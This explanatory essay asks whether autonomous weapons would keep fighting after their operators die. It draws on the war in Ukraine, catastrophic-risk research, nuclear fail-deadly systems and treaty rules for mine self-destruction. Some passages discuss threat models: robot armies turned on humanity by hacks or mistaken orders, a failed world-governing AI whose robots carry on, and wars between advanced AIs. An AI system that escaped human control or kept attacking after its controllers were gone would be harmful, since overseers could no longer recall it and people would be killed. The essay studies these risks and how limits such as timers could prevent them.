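# Autonomous weapons that keep fighting after the human combatants are gone

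## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its user gives it a task, such as destroying radars within a certain area, and its sensors and software determine which radars it attacks and when. Because nobody has to approve each attack, such weapons could outlast the people who launched them. The question is whether they would keep fighting, for how long, and what would stop them. The question also matters for nuclear strategy, because nuclear-armed governments have long planned for retaliation that would take place after their own destruction.

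Few authors have written about this exact scenario. Diplomats and lawyers who work on autonomous weapons mostly argue about civilian protection and legal responsibility, and they generally assume that some government survives to be held responsible. Any answer has to rely on inference from related cases, mainly the robots now fighting in Ukraine and the nuclear systems of the Cold War.

### What "gone" can mean

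"The humans are gone" can describe at least three situations, which differ in whether anyone remains to order a halt, supply the machines, or be deterred. This division comes from reasoning about the question, not from the literature.

In the mildest situation, soldiers have left the battlefield or died there while both governments survive. Nearly everything that normally ends a war is still in place. Leaders can agree to a ceasefire, depots keep sending batteries and ammunition, and each side has cities and leaders that the other can threaten. The new, narrow difficulty is that the ceasefire has to reach the machines by some signal, and a machine without a receiver will carry on with its task.

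The problem is worse when an attack destroys one or both governments but part of the population survives. A surviving government can recall its own machines but not the enemy's, and there may be nobody left who is entitled to surrender those. A surviving general or mayor might want to call them off but lack the codes, the radio link or the authority. Supply would probably continue for a while from existing stocks and then falter, depending on how many workers and factories remained. Threats cannot influence a destroyed government, but they may still influence a surviving enemy and whoever takes over.

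If every human is dead, nobody can order a halt, nobody can refuel or repair anything, and there is nobody to deter. The fighting can then end only because of something in the machines or their surroundings, such as a time limit in the software, a flat battery, corrosion or a lack of targets. How the humans died, whether from the weapons or a pandemic, is a separate question.

A weapon with no radio link cannot tell whether its operators are briefly away or their whole state has ceased to exist. It does the same thing in either case, so for that kind of weapon the answer depends on what its makers and users decided before launch.

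The popular picture of machines fighting on alone comes from fiction, which is not evidence that it could happen. In Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety" (1953), underground automatic factories build bladed robots for one side of a nuclear war. The factories then design new models that pass for human, and by the end these models have begun to build weapons against one another. In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), a starship crew lands on a planet where swarms of tiny metal machines dominate the land. A scientist aboard guesses that they descend from the robots of a long-dead alien expedition, and that ages of conflict among the machines favoured the small and simple ones. Both plots need machines that build other machines, because otherwise the fighting would end when the original machines broke down.

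### From remote control to full autonomy

Humans can still make the decisions on a battlefield that has no soldiers on it. Under remote control, a person steers the machine and decides when it fires. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) describes a Ukrainian ground robot with a mounted machine gun that was operated this way and reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025. If its operators had died, the gun would have stopped firing.

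A supervised weapon can pick targets and fire by itself while a person watches and can step in. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare, 2019) gives the US Navy's Phalanx gun as an example. The gun can fire on its own when planes or missiles attack the ship, but it cannot go looking for targets, and operators are always present to take control. A fully autonomous weapon operates without this supervision. Klare's example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that can loiter over an area for several hours, searching for enemy radars and destroying them. Specialists often describe these arrangements as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

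Sources disagree about how to classify some autonomous weapons. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on the subject, classes Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as out-of-the-loop because a person can hardly monitor and react at the machine's speed. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, does not class the same systems as fully autonomous because they are local and defensive, do not target humans, and fire only after people have switched them on in an emergency.

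For a war that continues after its soldiers are gone, the more useful test is what the machine does when its supervisor disappears. A Phalanx left running on a ship whose crew had died would presumably keep shooting at incoming missiles until it ran out of ammunition or power. Supervision also depends on communication. Sharkey points out that the operator of a swarm can abort an attack only while the link holds, and jamming can cut it. Klare adds that commanders might tell drones to fire at their own discretion if they lose contact with their controllers. A force can thus go from supervised to fully autonomous within a day, with no change to its hardware.

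Governments have moved slowly towards a common definition of an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complained in July that there was still no agreement on what the term meant. Governments discuss the definition mainly in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can fit this description even if a human sets the parameters of the target.

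On 4 September 2026 the treaty's 128 member states reached consensus on the basic elements, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). During that final session the chair explained how the group understood its description. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he said that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for. He added that a weapon falls under the description if people give it a category of targets and it selects the individual targets. That reading suits this question because a weapon can keep its capabilities after its users die.

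Agreement on a description has not produced a treaty. The convention's review conference in November 2026 gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding one, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asks for the eventual rules to go further and ban all autonomous weapons that target people.

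### How far autonomy had gone in combat by late 2026

Most of the evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, and much of it comes from one of the two armies. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how much humans were involved in a particular attack, and this caution applies to all of the evidence.

The most common form of autonomy is guidance that keeps working when radio is jammed. The Russian and Ukrainian armies jam radio so heavily that many radio-controlled drones never reach their targets. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes the usual arrangement, in which an operator finds and designates a target, then software guides the drone for the last seconds and stays locked on after the radio link drops. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. The Decoder's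 *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that it raises hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Ukraine's defence ministry claimed in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and it maintains that a human decides when to use the technology. Such a drone would complete its attack if the operator died in the final seconds, but it would not go on to choose another target.

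Some drones appear to do more of the targeting themselves. Analysts told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of its Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away, and that AI then directs them onto whatever Russian military targets they find (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*).

The clearest public case of an attack in which no human chose the target happened on 6 July 2026. Hindustan Times, relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that a small Russian drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. Operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line and had no radio link to them afterwards. One drone's software then selected a target, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment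 building and killed three people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

This account comes from Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators, so it represents only one side of the war, but physical evidence supports it. The wreckage had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. In two of the drones, investigators found an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer and could read the stored terrain images and the code that specified the targets. If the computer had been encrypted, the drone might have looked like any other with last-mile guidance, because the airframe, camera and computer can be identical. Other attacks of this type may well have gone unrecognised. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* notes that Ukrainian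 intelligence has also described a Russian model, the V2U, that selects its own targets. The Decoder's article from the spring cites a CSIS finding that there was no full autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield, which is out of date if the investigators are right about Zaporizhzhia.

Ground robots have gone furthest in replacing soldiers at the front, though they have far less independence. An officer of Ukraine's Third Army Corps said the gun robot that held its position for 45 days was the only thing there. People controlled it remotely throughout, and serviced and reloaded it every 48 hours. Use of ground robots has grown very fast. Ukraine counted about 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, and *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, from the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, gives more than 25,000 for August alone. Those totals include supply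 runs and evacuations of wounded soldiers as well as combat.

Attacks by machines alone have followed. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that drones and ground robots had taken a Russian position without any infantry, and that the Russians there had surrendered. Dagens' *Ukraine says robots and drones captured enemy position in first-of-its-kind assault* notes that independent verification of this claim is limited. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, describes a smaller action near Dobropillya in which three aerial drones and two armed ground robots killed a five-man Russian squad. By November Ukraine had attempted a larger assault of this kind, which Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports was defeated by Russian drones.

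Drone operators still controlled the robots at Dobropillya. Homeland Security News Wire's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* explains that most ground robots need a constant control link, by radio or fibre-optic cable. An enemy can jam the radio, while the cable limits the robot's range and can be cut by a blast. Any autonomy these robots have tends to cover single tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions.

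Two parts of the scenario already exist, but separately. Ukraine has robots that hold ground or attack with no soldier beside them, but they depend on distant operators and frequent servicing. Russia, if the Zaporizhzhia evidence is sound, has drones that need no operator after launch, but each destroys itself in a single attack. Autonomous weapons can therefore already fight on after their users are dead in a trivial sense, for the length of one flight. Those drones would have flown on to the petrol station even if a shell had killed the launch crew a minute after take-off. A longer war without people would need machines that can both operate independently and keep going, and no public report from Ukraine describes such machines.

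Armed forces elsewhere are preparing for more autonomy, at least on paper. A revised US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, says that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. In December the Pentagon set near-term deadlines for shaping a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

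### Terms from nuclear deterrence

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by the forces that survive an enemy's first attack. Governments spend heavily to protect those forces, for instance by putting missiles on submarines, because an enemy who expected to destroy them all at once might be tempted to try. Under mutual assured destruction, each side can destroy the other even after suffering the first attack, so neither can expect to gain by starting a nuclear war.

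A system is fail-deadly if its designers made the loss of command trigger an attack. The usual example is Perimeter, the Soviet and now Russian system for ordering nuclear retaliation after the leadership's destruction. The remotely controlled gun in Ukraine, by contrast, stops when its operators do. An autonomous weapon can do either, depending on how it was programmed to respond to losing contact. The drones at Zaporizhzhia had no contact with command, so they would have attacked whether or not anyone in command was still alive.

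Deterrence works by influencing living people before a war. A government threatens retaliation, openly or by hinting, so that an enemy will decide not to attack, and the threat succeeds if nobody has to carry it out. Retaliation after the government is destroyed may still influence survivors or other states. Once all humans are dead, it can influence nobody, and a machine that kept retaliating would be carrying out a threat that had already failed.

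## The main views and who holds them

Researchers on catastrophic risk, weapon safety and nuclear deterrence hold four views that bear on whether machines would keep fighting without people. Some of these views are presented here as arguments that combine premises from different authors.

### The fighting could go on

Turchin makes the fullest case in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, a 2018 article. The title refers to a fictional video in which a drone weighing about 100 grams recognises a person, attaches itself to his head and explodes. Turchin asks what would have to happen for swarms of such drones to threaten humanity as a whole.

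Turchin describes several ways in which a very large drone army could come to exist and attack humans indiscriminately. In an arms race, each side builds far more weapons than it needs because it expects to lose most of them to a first strike or to the enemy's defences. He thinks this is why the Soviet nuclear arsenal was about 100 times larger than was needed to do unacceptable damage to an undefended United States. In a world war for control of the planet, governments would also want weapons that could attack everywhere and police the territory afterwards, and he thinks only robots could do both. Once the army exists, it could attack all humans without any government wanting that, either because someone gave a mistaken order or because hackers took over a centrally controlled force.

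The machines might also outlast the war. Turchin expects a small drone that recharges itself from sunlight to cover only about 10 kilometres a day, but adds that such drones, if lost on a battlefield, could roam the Earth for a long time. He compares them with landmines, which go on injuring civilians for decades after a war. Unlike a landmine, though, a drone can move around and look for new targets.

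Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, list a wrong command to a robotic army among the catastrophes that fairly simple AI could cause, well before any system matched human intelligence. They also consider wars between much more advanced AIs, some of which might govern countries. People could die in such a war without being its targets, much as fallout from a nuclear war would reach neutral countries. They say these wars have been little studied because most researchers expect either one AI to get far ahead of the rest or several to bargain and merge.

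In another scenario, closer to the question, they write that if a single AI governed the world and then broke down, its robots could keep working without central supervision, and military drones among them could start wars. The lost commander in that scenario is a machine, but a drone that had lost its human commanders would be in much the same position. They also mention an automated economy that carries on with no people in it. They present it as a way machines might gradually push humans out, but such an economy could in principle also keep supplying an army.

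Mark Gubrud, who trained as a physicist and taught on peace and war at the University of North Carolina, suggests why living people might not call the machines off in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*. He sees the danger as war itself, and his argument doesn't depend on an evil machine with its own purposes. Rival states fear falling behind, so they hand decisions to machines that react faster than people can. Each side designs its network in secret, so nobody can test how the networks will behave when they meet in a crisis. They could start a war by accident and escalate it before anyone recognized the false alarm. During several Cold War crises, one person or a few decided not to take the next step, but Gubrud points out that a machine simply executes its program. Leaders could end up "nominally still in command yet unable to control events at superhuman speed".

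Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, give another reason to expect more wars of this kind. They argue that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the immediate casualties of waging war, and therefore the political damage to governments that wage it.

The combined argument has four premises. Rival states have reasons to build very large autonomous forces. A war, a mistaken order or a hack could turn those forces on people in general. Nobody could stop them, because the fighting moves too fast or because everyone with the authority to call them off is dead. And some of the machines could keep working for a long time without supplies or repair. If all four are true, the fighting could continue after all the human combatants had died, and perhaps after all humans had.

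None of these authors states the whole argument, and the premise about endurance has the least support. Turchin says that drones would have to operate independently for "days to years" to pose a serious threat. He concedes that their moving parts may make them more fragile than a smartphone, which can run for years if someone keeps charging it. Gubrud's argument concerns how a war starts and escalates, and a war that escalates very fast might also end quickly.

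Turchin himself thinks the worst outcome improbable. He puts the chance of human extinction through drone swarms at roughly 1 percent, and it would take a particular chain of events:

- Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person, arrives late. Otherwise it would overtake drones as the main danger.
- States stockpile drones in enormous numbers, which requires a price below $10 each and perhaps below $1.
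- The drones can travel more than 1,000 kilometres, possibly aboard larger carriers, and can get past defences.
- Somebody accidentally orders an attack on all humans.

Turchin does not calculate the 1 percent from these conditions or say what period it covers, so it is best read as a considered guess. It covers only extinction, and the chance that drones would cause extinction and machines would then keep fighting must be smaller. He considers it much more likely that drones would contribute to a catastrophe that also involved nuclear and biological weapons.

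### It would soon stop

*Humanity's Final Arms Race* (Common Dreams, 2021) warns about autonomous weapons by comparing them to a runaway gun, a machine gun with a defect that keeps it firing after the gunner releases the trigger. Someone can stop a runaway gun by breaking its ammunition belt, but an autonomous weapon has no gunner beside it to do this. The comparison also gives a reason for reassurance, because even a runaway gun stops when it runs out of ammunition.

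Paul Scharre has done the most to work out what this means for autonomous weapons. He led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on them and later became director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he considers a weapon that has begun attacking the wrong targets when nobody can intervene. He writes that, in the most extreme case, it continues until its magazine is empty. The World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* describes the same limit.

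Scharre's key concept is damage potential, the amount of harm a failing weapon could do before a person corrects it. He lists what it depends on:

- the weapon's armament and the kind of target it attacks
- the time between the failure and the correction
- the speed at which it attacks
- the amount of ammunition it carries
- the distance it can cover

Scharre assumes that a person will eventually notice a weapon's failure and step in. If everybody is dead, nobody can do so, and only ammunition, fuel and reach limit the damage. A heavy bomber and a small drone with a pistol would both eventually stop, but the bomber could do far more harm first. Scharre also expects even a fully autonomous system to stop at some point because it has completed its task.

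The argument for a short war is that a weapon can carry only so much ammunition and energy, and without people nobody replaces either. Each weapon stops fighting when one of them runs out, and the war ends when all the weapons have stopped. Public information about today's machines fits this well. Ukraine's gun robot depended on frequent reloading, and the Zaporizhzhia drones could each attack only once.

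Scharre warns that identical autonomous weapons share the same software, so one flaw could make a whole fleet fail at the same moment. This could do far more damage than a single weapon failing, and might be catastrophic, but the fleet's ammunition would still limit the damage.

In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he gives another reason to expect a quick end. AI does not make missiles or aircraft fly much faster. He suggests that a missile exchange between two highly automated forces might be over within about ten hours, leaving one side with a dominant advantage. He is describing only the opening exchange, and a ground war would take longer.

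Scharre also disputes that there would be huge swarms. He answered the video with a 2017 article, "Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'". According to Turchin, the physicist Max Tegmark and several co-authors replied that nations may well have an incentive to build large drone armies, that small drones are hard to defend against, and that terrorists could obtain them in quantity. Scharre had been more reassuring on all three points. The war in Ukraine has since supported his critics on the first point, at least about the number of drones, because both armies now rely on them. But they use them mainly as battlefield weapons, and neither has built a swarm meant to kill a whole population.

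Ammunition limits how many attacks a weapon can make, but a weapon that fires only when a target appears may keep a full magazine for years. A landmine has a single charge and can still kill someone decades later. The image of a runaway gun can therefore mislead, because such a gun fires continuously. The battery and materials limit how long a weapon can wait. Resupply by machine would further weaken the argument that these weapons would soon run out of ammunition. Turchin's catalogue of possible future drones includes a self-sufficient swarm with its own repair and supply craft, but that is speculation, and the swarm would still depend on stocks people had left behind.

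Scharre fears that even living people might struggle to stop a machine war. In a "flash war", the two sides' machines would provoke each other into escalation faster than anyone could intervene. Stock exchanges can halt trading automatically when prices swing too violently, but he told 80,000 Hours that war has no good equivalent. He worries about how much destruction would happen before humans regained control.

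### Nuclear weapons are the greater danger

Some researchers think the attention paid to killer robots is misplaced. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, ask which military uses of AI could cause a global catastrophe, meaning at least a million deaths across several regions within minutes to several years. They conclude that drone swarms are unlikely to do this in the near future and that AI in and around nuclear forces is much more dangerous.

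Their doubts about swarms are mostly practical. Tiny drones have too little power, range and payload to kill many people, and factories make far fewer of the larger ones. A government that wanted to kill on a huge scale already has other means, and swarms do not appear to be cheaper. Even a very large swarm would probably do about as much damage as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, far less than a modern hydrogen bomb.

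Nuclear arsenals, by contrast, already hold the necessary destructive power. By one estimate that Maas and colleagues cite, the US war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. All that is missing is an event that leads somebody to use the weapons, and they describe several ways in which AI could supply one even if it never controls a launch:

- Faster warfare could leave leaders less time to check a warning.
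- False information generated by AI could mislead them about what an enemy is doing.
- AI could help attackers break into the computers and communication links through which governments control their nuclear weapons.
- Faults could spread from AI in supporting systems, such as the electricity grid.
- Leaders could act rashly because they believe that an enemy's AI gives it an advantage, whether or not it does.

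They also warn of a third party that deliberately tricks two nuclear powers into fighting each other.

On this view, a global catastrophe requires enormous destructive power and something that releases it. Autonomous weapons do not yet have that power, but nuclear forces do, and AI makes their use more likely. The combination of AI and nuclear weapons is therefore the larger danger.

Maas and colleagues' argument about production is dated. It relies on a 2019 forecast that armed forces worldwide would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, but Ukraine can now reportedly launch its Hornets by the hundred. Maas and colleagues did allow for higher production, noting that a government expecting war with an equal might greatly increase it and that in 2020 the US Navy was discussing how to deal with "super swarms" of up to a million drones. They also leave open the risk from drones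 that carry chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Their comparison with nuclear arsenals has held up better than the forecast, because a few hundred drones with conventional warheads are still far less destructive than a few hundred nuclear bombs.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper addressed to the US Congress, also shifts attention away from killer robots. It argues that fully autonomous weapons are not new, and that the most urgent problem is the spread of modern AI into a much wider range of military work.

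If Maas and colleagues are right, a world without people would more likely result from a nuclear war than from a robot war, and any machines still fighting in it would be left over from that nuclear war. However, they define a catastrophe by the number of deaths, regardless of how long machines keep shooting, so a few hundred robots attacking one another in an empty country would not count as one.

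### A response that outlives its makers keeps the peace

Advocates of automatic nuclear retaliation see a weapon that acts after its owners are dead as a source of safety rather than danger, provided the enemy knows about it beforehand.

Supporters of automatic retaliation argue that it deters a first strike. A government might strike first if it believed that killing the enemy's leaders, or cutting them off from their forces, would prevent retaliation. With an automatic response, retaliation would follow even if every leader died in the first minutes. In their view, an attacker who understands this has nothing to gain by striking.

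Scharre explains a more moderate version to 80,000 Hours. Nuclear planners want their weapons to work whenever a legitimate order comes and never without one. If an enemy learns that an order might not get through, it may take greater risks, so automation that makes the response more reliable could discourage an attack. Scharre accepts this reasoning but wants humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

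The most extreme version of the idea is the doomsday machine, a hypothetical device associated with the American strategist Herman Kahn that would automatically destroy all human life if an enemy took a specified action. Turchin and Denkenberger describe it as the embodiment of mutual assured destruction and add that nobody is known to have built one. The closest real system is Perimeter, and accounts differ on how automatic it is. According to Maas and colleagues, once someone had switched it on in a crisis, it would launch the Soviet arsenal more or less automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. It still included a few human operators. Foreign Affairs (2024) describes it as passing the authority to launch to a fairly junior officer in a bunker, which would leave the last decision with a person. Russian officials said in 2018 that it was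 still in operation.

A few American commentators, notably Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have called for a US counterpart that uses AI. Maas and colleagues report that senior US defence officials reject the idea and that few governments seem interested in fully automating a nuclear launch.

The main objection is that the system might act when there has been no attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was malfunctioning. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the system because it was new. Scharre says an automatic system would have done whatever it was programmed to do. Perimeter reportedly requires a loss of contact with the leadership as well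 as signs of an attack, which makes such a mistake less likely but does not rule it out.

These advocates have missiles in mind, not robot armies. Turchin suggests that the reasoning behind huge nuclear arsenals and doomsday weapons could also lead states to build drone armies of strategic size. He means this as a warning, because somebody might later use such an army by accident.

### What the literature leaves out

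Several of these authors complain that hardly anyone is studying their part of the problem. Turchin wrote that few people had asked whether drones could cause a global catastrophe. Five years later, Maas and colleagues found that researchers on global catastrophes had paid little attention to military AI, and that people in the debate about killer robots had seldom considered how many people such weapons could kill at most.

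None of them discusses what the machines would do after the last human dies. The closest are Turchin's remark about lost drones and the scenario of robots that keep working after a governing AI has failed. One likely reason is that people study catastrophes to prevent deaths, and after extinction there are none left to prevent. The gap matters more in milder situations, where a government has collapsed but people still live among its weapons.

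### Where the views part

Turchin and Scharre differ first on whether the order to fight has an end. Turchin's worst case depends on an order that never expires, which he sums up in a three-line program. Scharre generally has in mind a weapon with a defined task that it will eventually complete. Turchin agrees that simple restrictions, such as an instruction to switch off after ten hours, would make autonomous drones much safer. It is uncertain whether armed forces would build in such limits, and whether the limits would still work after a hack or a mistaken command.

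Turchin allows for the machines lasting years, while the image of the runaway gun suggests hours. Much of the difference arises because the two views assume different machines. A drone uses up its supplies faster if it flies and fires continuously than if it rests, recharges and waits. Evidence about batteries, engines and corrosion could narrow the disagreement, but it would not settle questions about strategy.

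Turchin and Maas and colleagues disagree less than it first appears about whether autonomous weapons could kill everyone. Turchin considers a future with vast numbers of very cheap drones and still puts the chance of extinction at only about 1 percent, while Maas and colleagues consider whether such weapons could kill a million people in the near future. Even if drones could never kill everyone, a pandemic or a nuclear war might, and the drones could still be operating afterwards.

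The disagreement over deterrence is about how wars begin. Advocates of automatic retaliation picture an enemy government that weighs the costs and decides not to attack. Gubrud expects the next great war to start through an accident between machines, which the threat of retaliation could not deter because nobody would have decided to attack.

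## Whether the order to kill would have an end

Turchin sums up his worst case as a three-step program: find a human, kill the human, repeat. The program has no condition for stopping. He describes it as something a computer virus might run, not as an order a general would give. He argues that anyone who took over a large robot army could turn it on humanity with a few lines of code.

The killing would still end. A machine that finds no human never reaches the second step, so it keeps searching until its power fails. Two robot armies running this program would not fight each other, because it targets only humans. With no humans left to find, the machines would rarely fire, and only when a sensor mistook a statue or an animal for a person. Survivors who came out of a shelter while the machines were still running would be in danger.

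An order can therefore remain in force indefinitely even if the fighting ends. Machines can keep fighting after the people are gone only if their orders also cover targets that still exist.

### What would be left to attack

Military orders are usually to fight a particular enemy, not humanity as a whole. Nobody has observed what such orders would lead to in a world without people, so any answer is an inference.

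If both sides have ordered their robots to destroy enemy forces and all the soldiers are dead, the only targets left are the other side's robots, so the machines fight until one side has none. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed a simple model of combat in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). If every machine can fire at every enemy machine, each side loses machines at a rate proportional to the number shooting at it. When the machines are equally good, the difference between the squares of the two numbers stays the same throughout the fight. An army of 1,000 robots that met 800 would destroy them all and have 600 left, because 1,000² − 800² = 600². If the machines were drones that each destroyed one enemy drone and themselves, the larger army would have 200 left. In both calculations, the fight ends because the larger army has no targets left. The model leaves out hiding, weather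 and ammunition, all of which could slow or stop the fight.

The winning machines might keep searching for targets. A weapon given a list of 40 radars is finished when it has hit the last of them, but an order to attack "enemy forces" has no fixed number of targets. If the weapon finds nothing, its sensors cannot show whether the enemy is gone or hiding. Shooting would become rarer, with an occasional exchange of fire when two stragglers met, and the search would continue until the batteries ran out.

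A machine ordered to deny an area to the enemy works much like a minefield, staying in place and attacking whatever enters. *Warfare* gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at any moving object within a set area. A commander could switch the gun off, but if nobody is alive to do so, the order lasts as long as the gun's supplies. A gun that fires at anything that moves might soon use up its ammunition on deer, while one that fires only at vehicles might never fire again.

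Two robot armies guarding their own ground, out of range of each other, would fight only if at least one had orders to go and find the other. If only one side had such orders, the fighting would last until its attackers were used up or the defenders were destroyed.

### Why an army might leave out an end condition

Jamming is the most obvious reason to let a weapon keep fighting after it loses contact with its operator. If the weapon stopped whenever it lost contact, an enemy could stop it with a jammer. Turchin expects better jamming to push armies towards more independent drones. Klare wrote in 2019 that the US Air Force was developing combat drones that could operate by themselves if they lost contact over heavily defended areas.

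Long missions are another reason an order to attack might have no time limit. Klare describes Sea Hunter, an experimental US Navy ship with no crew, designed to search the oceans for submarines for months at a time. Sea Hunter was to report what it found to people on shore, but Klare expected that some later vessels might attack submarines on their own. Planners who cannot predict where a submarine will be weeks ahead may hesitate to set a date for the attack order to expire.

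Armies also have to worry about forged signals, because an enemy who could imitate the recall signal could disarm a whole force at once, and one who could send other commands might take it over. The surest protection is to build the weapon without a receiver, as the builders of the Zaporizhzhia drones apparently did, but then the army cannot recall it either.

These arguments count mainly against end conditions that depend on radio. An enemy cannot jam a clock inside the weapon, and a long mission calls for a longer time limit rather than no limit. Turchin's own suggestions are that the weapon switch off after ten hours and stay within a defined area. Neither requires contact with an operator, although a drone that relies on satellite navigation could lose track of the boundary if someone jammed the signal. Only a government that wanted its weapons to keep attacking after its own destruction,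 the idea behind Perimeter, would have a strong reason to reject every limit.

Most armies would have good reasons to limit the order to kill. The first is the safety of their own troops. *Military Operations* (US General Accounting Office, 2002), a report on American landmines in the 1991 Gulf War, found that some US commanders had been reluctant to use mines because they feared slowing their own advance and killing their own soldiers, even though these mines had self-destruct timers. A drone that attacks vehicles with no limit on time or place creates the same problem for an army that hopes to advance.

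An open-ended order also wastes weapons, because a reusable drone that keeps searching ground the enemy has left will eventually crash there instead of returning to fly again. And a government that cannot stop its own machines cannot keep a ceasefire, which weakens its position in negotiating one.

A deliberate order would usually contain some limit. Open-ended fighting is more likely to come from a mistake, a hack, a failed end condition or a plan for retaliation than from an ordinary battle plan.

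### Rules that require weapons to stop

Governments first agreed on rules of this kind for sea mines, in Hague Convention VIII of 1907, after mines drifted into shipping lanes during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. The convention forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless if it misses. These weapons are the opposite of fail-deadly, because they disarm when humans lose control of them.

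The convention also obliges each country to do its utmost to remove its own mines at the end of the war. If nobody is left, nobody can do this, but a mine built to the one-hour rule would still disarm itself. Under every later rule too, only the requirements that engineers have built into the weapon can work after its users are dead.

The most exact requirements are in Amended Protocol II of 1996, an agreement on mines and booby traps under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The United States, Russia and China are all parties to it, though none of them has joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines outright. The protocol covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance, as well as hand-laid ones outside marked areas. It sets two limits:

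- No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- A back-up feature must disable the mines that remain, so that no more than one in 1,000 of all the activated mines still works after 120 days.

Of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could remain after 30 days, but no more than 10 could still work after 120. If the self-destruct mechanism failed in all 1,000, the back-up, self-deactivation, would have to disable at least 990 of them. Self-deactivation happens when an essential part, such as the battery, runs down permanently. A failed explosive charge can still be dangerous to anyone who handles it, even when the mine no longer works as a mine.

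Even a standard that allows only one weapon in 1,000 to still work after four months would leave many running if armies used enough of them. Turchin imagines tens of billions of small drones, and one in 1,000 of 10 billion is 10 million. The calculation also assumes that the shut-off mechanisms work as designed. The General Accounting Office reported that a clearance contractor in Kuwait found well over a thousand American mines that had failed to destroy themselves, far more than the Pentagon's claimed reliability implied. Software timers could also share a flaw across a whole fleet, a risk Scharre warns about, whereas a flat battery disables a drone whatever its software does.

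Mines inside a fenced and marked area are exempt from these limits as long as soldiers watch over the area. The soldiers must clear the mines before they abandon the area, but the protocol excuses an army that loses control of the ground through enemy action. If the guards died in an attack, the mines could lawfully remain active with nobody watching them.

None of these limits applies to a drone that roams in search of targets. The protocol defines a mine as a munition placed on, under or near a surface that explodes because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has borrowed part of that definition for its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would cover any weapon that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" can trigger, including the machines in Turchin's program, whether or not they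 moved.

The US military's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The first version, from 2012, required testing to show that a weapon would complete its engagements within the time commanders and operators intended. The January 2023 version added a limit on geographic area. A weapon that cannot keep to these limits must break off the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If the operators are dead and cannot give that input, a weapon built to this policy should stop.

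The directive, however, sets no maximum length for a mission. A commander could intend one to last an hour or three months, and the directive would allow either if the weapon passed review. It is also an internal rule, which a later administration can rewrite without asking Congress or any other country. Officials and analysts were already debating it in 2026, when Tan argued against overhauling the Pentagon's definitions.

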